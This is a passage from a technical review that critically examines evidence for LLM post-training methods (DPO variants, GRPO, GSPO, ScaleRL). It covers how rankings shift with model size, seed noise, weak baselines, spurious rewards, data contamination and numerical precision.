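|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | Not reported |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | Not reported | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run | Not run |
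| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Among the five methods Li ran at 7B, SimPO rose from last at 1.5B to first, and SFT fell from first to last. Li calls this a complete inversion, and it nearly was, but IPO stayed ahead of KTO. Li concludes that rankings on models of 3B or smaller don't predict results at 7B, so developers should test methods at the size they intend to use.

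### How secure is the 7B ranking?

Li planned two seeds per method at 7B, but a software bug kept the seed from reaching the program that orders the training data. Runs with different seeds came out identical, so each 7B score effectively comes from a single run. Li fixed the bug and repeated the comparison with three seeds at 1.5B and one or two at 3B, but not at 7B.

At 7B, SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points, or 26 test problems. Repeated runs of the same method at smaller sizes differed by more than that. At 1.5B, SimPO originally scored 43.4, while three new runs scored 36.9, 38.1 and 41.1. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.5 and 12.4. Chance could easily explain SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B, though probably not its 9.4-point lead over SFT.

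The scoring rule matters even more. Switching to the lenient rule moves SimPO from first to fourth of five at 7B and puts DPO first. SFT still falls from first at 1.5B to last at 7B, so some of the reordering between model sizes appears under both rules.

Li attributes that win to good formatting, because SimPO's strict score at 7B is 4.9 points above its lenient one. But a model that formats its answers well should score about the same under both rules. The strict score can be higher only if the lenient rule misses correct answers that the strict rule finds. This could happen if the model keeps writing after its answer, which would be a flaw, and the lenient rule picks up a later number.

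Formatting also distorts the 3B results. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7 percent under the strict rule and 62.9 percent under the lenient one. After SFT, the strict score was about 7 points higher but the lenient score was 19 points lower, so whether training helped at 3B depends on the rule. Li attributes the 67.9-point rise in DPO's score between 3B and 7B to model size, but the untrained models already differ by 65.1 points under the same rule.

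Li also changed the training method between sizes, training all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison but using LoRA at 7B. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. To separate the effects of LoRA and size, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO with LoRA at 3B. The three methods ranked in the same order as with full training, which supports Li's view that LoRA didn't cause the reversal. But SFT scored 18.04 and SimPO 6.90 with LoRA, exactly the same as with full training. LoRA and full training train different sets of weights and would rarely match that closely, so someone should check that the LoRA setting took effect.

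### Could tuning explain it?

Li used the same learning rate for every method at every size, and set β to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO. But β multiplies a sum over all tokens in DPO and an average per token in SimPO, so the same value has very different effects.

Each loss pushes z up with strength 1/(1 + e^z), which shrinks as z rises. Suppose the answers have 100 tokens and training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers from zero to 0.5 per token. DPO's z is then 0.1 × 50 = 5, and its push has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. SimPO's z is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.45, and its push has fallen only from 0.62 to 0.61. SimPO's z would not reach zero until a typical token in the preferred answer was about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected answer.

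With these settings, SimPO keeps updating the model at almost full strength long after DPO has stopped. This could do more harm to a small model that still has a lot to learn than to a 7B model that already solves most of the problems. A different β might have removed SimPO's deficit at 1.5B, and a higher learning rate might have helped SFT at 7B, where it gained only 0.6 points.

Li defends using default settings for the DPO variants as realistic, since most practitioners don't tune each method. That is a fair reason to report the results, but at each model size they rank the variants only under those default settings. Comparing the methods themselves would require tuning each one at 1.5B and again at 7B.

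### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also trained 20 versions of DPO on the 1.5B model, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than the original, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. With 19 comparisons, a version could easily look better by luck, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05.

But with five seeds, the test could miss large gains. The best version, ORPO, led DPO by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, and still did not pass the test. A version that varies as much between seeds as DPO did would need a lead of about 6 points to pass. Li states that the design could reliably detect effects of 1 point, which can't be right if a lead of 4.1 points fell short. Li's estimate that the choice of loss function is worth only about 1 point is doubtful for the same reason.

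It is also unclear how many of these 100 runs were independent. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 versions had the same final training loss for all five seeds, yet the reported test scores differ for every version. Identical models would have given identical answers, because Li always took each model's most probable next token. The safest conclusion is that no version was clearly better than DPO, which is weaker than saying the choice makes no difference.

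Even a perfect version of this experiment would provide little evidence about the tweaks in GRPO-style training. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so it has no rollouts to generate, no group-based advantage and no importance ratio to clip. Li didn't run any reinforcement learning at 3B or 7B because each run needed two GPUs.

Li's completed reinforcement learning runs are hard to interpret. GRPO scored slightly below SFT at 0.5B but had the best result at 1.5B, perhaps because the larger model found enough correct answers to learn from. CISPO ended far below the untrained model at both sizes. Its runs produced undefined numbers and clipped 73 to 85 percent of tokens. These problems suggest a faulty implementation or setting, especially since CISPO improved another 1.5B model by more than 8 points in Zhou's comparison.

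Li found a second reversal when testing the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of harder problems, where SimPO rose to second of five and GRPO fell to fourth. But all five scores lie within 0.54 points of each other, and the sampling error of a single score is about 0.6 points, so these results don't support any ranking.

### ScaleRL on a mixture-of-experts model

Meta's evidence on model size is narrower but concerns reinforcement learning directly. Khatri and colleagues used ScaleRL to train Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. They fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued training to about 50,000. The later results stayed close to the curve's forecast.

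The fitted ceiling was 0.710 for Scout. For the 8B model, it was 0.610 with the standard batch and 0.645 with the larger batch in the 100,000 GPU-hour run. Khatri and colleagues don't list a larger batch for Scout, so 0.610 is probably the better comparison. The resulting 10-point difference is as large as the biggest gain from any tweak in their first-round ablations, and much larger than anything in the leave-one-out runs.

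The paper also reports that Scout passed the 8B model's performance using one sixth of the 8B model's reinforcement learning compute. The fitted parameters suggest Scout could have done so with even less. If it started at a pass rate between 35 and 50 percent, its fitted curve reaches the 8B model's final level after roughly 6,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with 100,000 for the 8B model. But Scout is a different model with its own pretraining, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain Scout, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is six times as efficient on a larger model.

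The run shows that the whole recipe works on a larger model, but not which parts are necessary there. Khatri and colleagues report only one leave-one-out result for Scout, on the 32-bit output layer. Removing this precision fix made no clear difference to the 8B model's ceiling, but Scout did better with it.

This is a single experiment, and the error margin of 0.02 comes from runs on the 8B model. Still, a larger benefit on Scout is plausible. In a mixture-of-experts model, small rounding differences can send a token to different experts in the generating program and the training program, increasing the mismatch between their probabilities. The precision fix doesn't prevent this, but it removes another source of error. If the result holds up, an ablation on the small model would have made a useful safeguard look redundant.

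Unfinished answers became less of a problem. The length limit cut off less than 2 percent of Scout's answers throughout training, and less than 1 percent for more than 90 percent of training. Khatri and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at controlling the length of their answers and following the instruction to stop thinking. A tweak that mainly prevents unfinished answers may therefore help less on a larger model.

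### GSPO's conflicting record

GSPO has the most direct claim to work at scale, because Zheng and colleagues designed it partly for mixture-of-experts models. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. Training with GSPO was stable, and it beat GRPO on training reward and benchmark scores with the same compute, even though they had carefully tuned GRPO's clipping range. They also say that the latest Qwen3 models were trained with GSPO.

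GRPO could train this model properly only with Routing Replay, which records which experts the old model used for each token and makes the updated model use the same ones when computing the importance ratio. This keeps the ratio steady but takes more memory and communication between GPUs. GSPO didn't need Routing Replay, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that their method fundamentally resolves the instability.

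Khatri and colleagues saw the opposite on Scout, where their GSPO runs repeatedly got worse partway through training. Going back to an earlier checkpoint didn't help, though it had worked on the 8B model. Zheng and colleagues describe almost the same failure for GRPO, where neither an earlier checkpoint nor careful tuning could rescue a collapsed run.

*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that GSPO's ratio for a whole answer stays steady even if 10 percent of tokens switch experts, because the geometric mean dampens outliers. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) objects that extreme tokens can still dominate the likelihood of the whole answer.

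Both can be right, because averaging shrinks the noise from routing changes, but GSPO's clipping range is also much narrower, so those changes can still decide which answers count toward the update. Suppose routing changes multiply or divide the ratios of 100 tokens in a 1,000-token answer by 1.1, at random. The ratio for the whole answer then typically moves by only about 0.001, far less than the 10 percent changes in single tokens but more than twice the upper limit of 0.0004 that Zheng and colleagues use. If the random factor is 2 instead of 1.1, the typical movement is about 0.007, which exceeds even the limits of 0.004 and 0.005 that worked on Meta's 8B model.

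Zheng and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. GSPO clipped about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, yet learned faster. They think this suggests that GRPO's token-level updates are noisy. It could also mean that GSPO works largely by discarding answers whose probabilities have changed too much.

Yao and colleagues found further support for this explanation on the same Qwen model. They trained it with a GSPO-style algorithm, once with the importance ratio as a weight and once without, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The overlap is expected with a clipping range as narrow as Zheng and colleagues', because the ratio of an answer inside that range differs from 1 by less than 0.05 percent. The ratio affects training almost entirely through clipping, as Yao and colleagues also argue for GRPO.

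Several differences between the setups could explain why GSPO failed on Scout. Zheng and colleagues made four updates per batch of rollouts, while ScaleRL lets the trainers get up to eight updates ahead and changes the model partway through an answer. Meta also needed a clipping range about ten times as wide on the 8B model. Meta's ratio compares probabilities from two different programs, which Zheng and colleagues suggest GSPO should tolerate, but they don't report a test. Meta's software may also have an undetected bug.

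Without an experiment that changes these factors one at a time, neither result refutes the other. GSPO stabilized at least one mixture-of-experts model in its developers' setup, but the claim that it stabilizes such models in general is too strong.

### How learning changes with model size

Neither study shows how the effect of reinforcement learning changes across a wide range of model sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained on more than 50,000 math problems, repeated each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems. Every run used GRPO, so the study doesn't compare tweaks, but it shows how much room for improvement a tweak would have at each size.

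They define the loss L as the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. For a model with N billion parameters and training compute C, they fit

$$
\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}
$$

E(N) is a constant for each model size, and k(N) is the learning efficiency. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−k). K_max is the limit that k approaches as models grow, and a model with N₀ billion parameters has half that efficiency. The table uses K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1, which come from one of the fits for the base models.

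| Model size | Learning efficiency k | Share of errors removed by doubling compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| 1.5B | 0.014 | 1.0% |
| 3B | 0.025 | 1.7% |
| 7B | 0.047 | 3.2% |
| 14B | 0.070 | 4.7% |
| 32B | 0.096 | 6.4% |
| 72B | 0.114 | 7.6% |

Efficiency doubles between 7B and 32B but rises by only 19 percent between 32B and 72B. Tan and colleagues call this saturation, but their evidence above 32B comes from a single model size. The limit is also uncertain, because the fitted value for Qwen2.5 ranges from 0.128 to 0.163 depending on the data and method. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, for which the limit was lower, at 0.074 to 0.091.

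Small-scale tests can miss a useful tweak, however long they run, because its effect on a small model may be no larger than the variation between runs. By these numbers, a tweak as good as doubling the compute would raise the pass rate of the 1.5B base model, which got about 91 percent of the test problems wrong, by 0.9 points. Repeated runs at that size had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so a single pair of runs would probably miss the gain. On the 72B model, the same tweak would add about 3.3 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points.

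In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve that also estimates the most that training can achieve. The estimated maximum gain is about 7 points for the 3B model, 19 for 7B, 25 for 14B, 33 for 32B and 31 for 72B. These figures are rough because the fit used only the first 30 percent of each run, but they suggest that a 3B model has much less to gain from any recipe, which leaves less room for two recipes to differ. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) reports a similar pattern in training for tool use, with limited gains at 0.5B and 1.5B and substantial gains in larger models up to 14B.

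A tweak that seems useless on a small model may be worth testing on a larger one. A tweak that helps a small model may also not help a larger one, because it can fix a fault that only small models have. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms might change their curves, and they didn't study mixture-of-experts models.

They did vary one algorithm setting, the number of rollouts per prompt, on the 7B models. The best number of rollouts increased with compute, consistent with *IsoCompute Playbook*.

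### What large developers use

Controlled comparisons on large models are scarce, so the table shows what developers use in their own models. It combines Khatri and colleagues' description of the choices behind several models from 2025 with Zheng and colleagues' account of Qwen3.

| Original GRPO choice | What later large recipes do |
|---|---|
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | Magistral and MiniMax-M1 drop it |
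| Token-level ratio with a symmetric clip | Magistral uses *DAPO*'s asymmetric clip, MiniMax-M1 uses CISPO, and later Qwen3 models use GSPO |
| Division by the prompt's standard deviation | Magistral uses the batch's standard deviation |
| No value model | ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking brings one back |
| Unanimous groups stay in the batch | Seed1.5-Thinking and MiniMax-M1 leave them out |
| Ordinary precision in the output layer | MiniMax-M1 uses 32-bit numbers |
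| A fixed limit on answer length | Qwen3 and GLM-4.1V interrupt long answers, while Kimi k1.5, Magistral and MiniMax-M1 penalize them |

A few tweaks recur. Khatri and colleagues include the asymmetric clip in their baseline because they consider it widespread, and they leave out the drift penalty, citing large training runs as the reason. Developers also agree that unanimous groups are wasteful, although they handle them differently. They have no consensus on the loss function or length control.

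Some choices also replace earlier ones. The Qwen team used Routing Replay until GSPO made it unnecessary. Later in 2025, the team published SAPO, which replaces the hard clip with a gradual one (blog post *从 PPO 到 SAPO*, 2026). Seed1.5-Thinking's algorithm, VAPO, returns to the older practice of training a value model, as PPO does.

If a successful large run used a tweak, then the tweak doesn't reliably break training on large models. But this doesn't show that the run would have been worse without the tweak, because developers rarely train the same large model twice. Khatri and colleagues note that the reports on Magistral, Kimi k1.5 and an earlier MiniMax model describe their training recipes without extensive experiments to show why the choices in them beat the baselines.

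The finished ScaleRL recipe doesn't show how little most of its parts matter individually on the 8B model. And when developers succeed with opposite choices, as with interruptions and length penalties, their success can't show that each choice is better than the other.

Developers also choose tweaks for reasons other than performance. Meta, for example, left out dynamic sampling because of software constraints. MiniMax and the Qwen team each use a loss function they invented, so they had more reason to make it work than to test alternatives. Others adopt a method based on its developers' claims. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, justifies its use of GSPO by saying that the method stabilizes mixture-of-experts training. Its use of GSPO is not independent evidence that this claim is true.

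How well GRPO works at scale depends heavily on the setup. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with this reinforcement learning method for 100,000 GPU-hours, while Meta's version of the same recipe became unstable after about 6,000. The hours aren't directly comparable because the companies used different GPUs and models. Still, DeepSeek's adoption of GRPO and Meta's test, each taken alone, would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the method works at scale.

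## Why do reported gains disappear?

Some gains disappear because conditions change. A tweak may add nothing when combined with another that fixes the same fault, or it may speed up the start of a run but lower the performance the run eventually reaches. Other gains came from luck, a fault in the baseline or a peculiarity of the starting model rather than a better algorithm, and they disappear under more careful testing.

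### Noise

Many papers judge tweaks on AIME, whose yearly set has 30 problems. If a model has an even chance of solving each one, a single attempt at the set has a standard error of

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx 0.091
$$

or about 9 points. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points, so a lead of two or three problems means very little.

A standard error of nine points is the worst case, because it assumes the model has an even chance of solving every problem. If the model always solves 10 problems, never solves another 10 and has an even chance on the remaining 10, its average is still 50 percent, but the standard error falls to 5.3 points.

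Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this noise by testing nine models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, since independent attempts at 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Differences in hardware also changed one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

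They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small, which cuts a standard deviation of 5 points to a standard error of 1.6. But repeated testing removes only the noise from sampling answers. Training the model again with another seed would produce a different model. If a team trains S models and tests each K times, the standard error of the average is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{train}}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{test}}^2/K}{S}}
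$$

where σ_train is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_test is the standard deviation between tests of one model. Suppose these are 3 and 5 points. Ten tests of a single trained model leave a standard error of 3.4 points, and 64 tests still leave 3.1. Four trained models with ten tests each bring it down to 1.7.

Reported gains can disappear because results vary widely between training runs. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems in ten successive rounds. Over five seeds, the average final pass rate was 20.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 15.7 to 25.1. Lin then added a rule that ended each round soon after the point at which the previous round had peaked. Two of three seeds beat the plain GRPO average, but the third collapsed in the last round and pulled the mean down to 17.0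 percent. A team that ran only one of the two better seeds would have reported an improvement.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models under a single setup. The table shows averages and standard deviations over ten tests for some of the models that started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Zhou's comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
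| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Open-RS's developers claimed gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks, but almost none appeared in the retest. Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR's improvement as robust, which seems slightly too strict. The standard error of a difference between two ten-test averages is 2 to 3 points here, so STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors. Its lead on AIME 2025 is only 1.7 points, though, which is well within the noise. Each row also describes one trained model, so we can't tell from the retest whether training again with the same recipe would work as well.

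### Selection

Noise does more damage when researchers try many versions and report the best. Suppose a team tests n tweaks that do nothing, and each score has the same standard error. Measured in standard errors, the best score will on average exceed the true baseline by

$$
\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx
$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. For 5 tweaks this is 1.2, for 20 it is 1.9 and for 100 it is 2.5. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of 20 worthless tweaks therefore looks 2.8 points better than the baseline. If each tweak has a 5 percent chance of passing a significance test by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests succeeds is 64 percent.

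The best and worst of the 14 algorithms in Zhou's ranking were 3.2 points apart. By the same calculation, if all 14 were equally good, a standard error of about 0.95 points would produce a gap that wide on average. Tan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.9 points between repeated runs of another 1.5-billion-parameter model, so chance alone might explain most of the ranking.

Picking the best seed can mislead even more than picking the best tweak. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model 16 times with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. The best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent on newly generated arithmetic problems, but the average gain across all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average.

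A team that tries many versions of a tweak can check the winner by running it and the baseline again with new seeds, which takes little compute compared with the search. If the tweak has no real effect, its expected lead in the new runs is zero, no matter how many versions the team tried. Readers have no similar protection when 20 teams each test one tweak and only the luckiest team publishes.

### Weak baselines

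In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below the one in its official release or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. Better prompts, better sampling settings or a better program for reading the final answer could have produced these gains without any training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that changing the answer-reading program alone can move scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

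*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, reports a starting score of 49.4 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points to 78.5 percent, but the gain is 14.2 points when measured from the higher baseline.

This subtraction may overcorrect, since better test settings could raise the trained model's score too. A fair comparison must test both models the same way, and outsiders can do that only if the developers release the trained model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that some comparisons give the trained model and the baseline unequal budgets, and that training can turn refusals to answer into confident guesses, which raises the score without improving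 the model's reasoning.

Software bugs can also weaken a baseline. Papers on mixed-policy methods, which mix worked solutions into reinforcement learning, claimed that these methods beat the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to two bugs in the software behind the SFT baselines.

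To save memory, training software often splits a batch into pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. In DeepSpeed, a widely used library, a bug made the update use only the first piece's gradients when the optimizer ran on the CPU instead of the GPU. Another library, OpenRLHF, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. If one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the shorter piece counts nine times as much as each token in the longer one.

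| SFT baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without either bug | 53.8 |

The mixed-policy methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug lowered only the baseline's score. Together, the bugs lowered that score by 5.7 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of Zhou's 14 algorithms.

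With a correct SFT stage, the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six math benchmarks with the Qwen model. The best published mixed-policy method, SRFT, averaged 53.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected sequence scored 43.7 and the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5. A version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning still reached 55.6 on the Qwen model, and it used less computation than either of the two mixed-policy methods for which Limozin and colleagues estimated computation.

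Part of SRFT's published advantage came from the training settings of its SFT baseline rather than a bug. SRFT's developers had trained the baseline with a larger batch, a different schedule and a tenth of the learning rate that other papers used. When Limozin and colleagues switched to the usual settings, the baseline's score rose from 48.3 to 53.8, and SRFT's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

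These corrections refute the published comparisons, but mixed-policy training may still be useful. SRFT still led on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9, and none of the papers tested mixed-policy training after a correct SFT stage.

### Gains from the starting model

Shao and colleagues' main result is stranger than a low baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with other signals.

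| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Agreement with a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned at random gave a Qwen model about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though they carry no information about mathematics. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. When a tweak adds a few points to a Qwen model, the gain may therefore be due to the model rather than the tweak.

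In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO. With random rewards, a token's advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average push on the token's probability is zero while the importance ratio stays inside the clipping range. Above the range, clipping cancels the push from positive advantages but not from negative ones, so the probability falls on average. Below the range, only the push from negative advantages is cancelled, and the probability rises. For most tokens, both effects move the probability back toward its earlier value.

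Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the upper limit for very likely tokens is above 1, which no probability can reach. That leaves only the upward push on these tokens, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same drift in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO moved towards the option that the starting model was already more likely to choose, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, showed no such bias.

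Shao and colleagues find that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90 percent of its answers contained code.

The shift toward code can explain only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, increasing the share with code from 65 to 90 percent would have raised the score from 49.4 to 57.6. Even a complete switch to code would have raised it only to 60.9, while the model trained with coin-toss rewards scored 70.8. Some of the rest probably comes from learning the answer format, which would fit the low starting score.

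### Memorized problems

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model did not reproduce the rest of any problem.

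Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They conclude that contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data, is the main reason spurious rewards seem to work.

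Contamination also casts doubt on gains from ordinary tweaks. Given 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Oat-Zero-7B from that model with Dr. GRPO. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest, Oat-Zero-7B scored 28.0 on AIME 2024, up from 20.7 for the starting model, but only 8.8 on AIME 2025, up from 8.7.

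But contamination can't be the only explanation. Mao and colleagues' 80 percent run, on an OLMo model, also used newly generated problems. That run was exceptional, but another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. When the same model was trained on its own answers with random rewards, it gained an average of 13.7 points across 16 runs. An earlier checkpoint gained only 2.9 points from exactly the same answers and rewards. The later checkpoint had been trained on 5 billion more tokens, from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text.

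The prompts also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run passed 23 percent. They infer that random rewards can bring out an ability the model has but rarely uses. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues against contamination, since its training problems are absent from Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. However, Wu and colleagues' objection concerns the test problems.

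Memory and unused ability probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the test. For judging a tweak, separating the two matters less than checking how much of the gain remains on another model family and on new problems. Models differ widely, for example, in how well they tolerate faulty rewards. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed, compared with 76 percent when all were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, attribute conflicting claims of this kind to differences in how well the starting model already suits the task.

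### Misleading scores before reinforcement learning

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2026) found that choosing a starting model with a high score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not reliably lead to a high score after reinforcement learning. The study covered hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and used more than a million GPU-hours. Training only on short examples, for instance, could improve the SFT score but often worsened the final result. Some models with better SFT scores ended up substantially worse than models that had skipped SFT.

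For example, suppose model A always solves half the training problems and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem 40 percent of the time. A has the higher pass rate, but GRPO can't improve it because all its rollouts for a given problem get the same reward. With eight rollouts per problem, about 98 percent of B's groups contain both right and wrong answers, so B gets a training signal from almost every problem.

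Kang and colleagues found that pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, predicts the final result much better when k is large. In the example, pass@8 is 50 percent for A and 98 percent for B. Loss on held-out reasoning examples also predicted the final result well. In an extreme case from tests by Mao and colleagues, two OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5 percent. With the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent.

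For this reason, results from comparing tweaks on one checkpoint may not hold on another. A method that encourages exploration may help a model like A but have no effect on B, even if their benchmark scores are similar.

### Numerical mismatch

Meta's precision fix addressed the mismatch between the program that generates answers and the program that updates the model. If the importance ratio uses a probability from each program, it combines two quantities:

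$$
\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{new}}}{\pi^{\mathrm{gen}}_{\mathrm{old}}}
=\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{new}}}{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{old}}}\times
\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{old}}}{\pi^{\mathrm{gen}}_{\mathrm{old}}}
$$

The labels "train" and "gen" refer to the training and generation programs, and "old" and "new" to the model before and after an update. The first factor on the right is the real change in the model. The second is numerical error, and clipping applies to the product of the two, without separating them. Some software avoids the problem in the ratio by recalculating the old probabilities with the training program. The rollouts still come from the generation program's slightly different distribution, so training is a little off-policy even though the ratio starts at exactly 1.

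Errors also accumulate over an answer. If each token's probability is off by about 1 percent in a random direction, the probability of a 10,000-token answer is typically off by a factor of about 2.7.

A tweak that compensates for this mismatch can produce a real gain in one team's software and none in another's. Zhou tested two such corrections, TIS and IcePop. Both finished about half a point behind plain GRPO, as one would expect if the mismatch in that setup was small.

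Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* for removing the error at its source. Most training uses bfloat16, which covers a very wide range of values but keeps only 8 significant binary digits. FP16, an older 16-bit format, keeps 11, so its rounding steps are an eighth as large. For a token with a score near 20, one rounding step changes the probability by about 1.6 percent in FP16, compared with 13 percent in bfloat16. Qi and colleagues claim that switching both the training and inference programs to FP16 largely eliminates the mismatch and makes training faster and more stable, without changing the algorithm.

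If they are right, some published corrections solve a problem that using FP16 would have prevented, and the gains from those corrections should vanish for anyone who switches to it. However, FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and it loses very small gradients unless the software scales them up. Meta's benefit from 32-bit precision in the output layer is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't test FP16.

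### When the null result is wrong

Supporters of a tweak can reply that a failed replication may be the faulty experiment. Often they have a point. To detect a true gain of δ points in four tests out of five, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a team needs roughly

$$
n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}
$$

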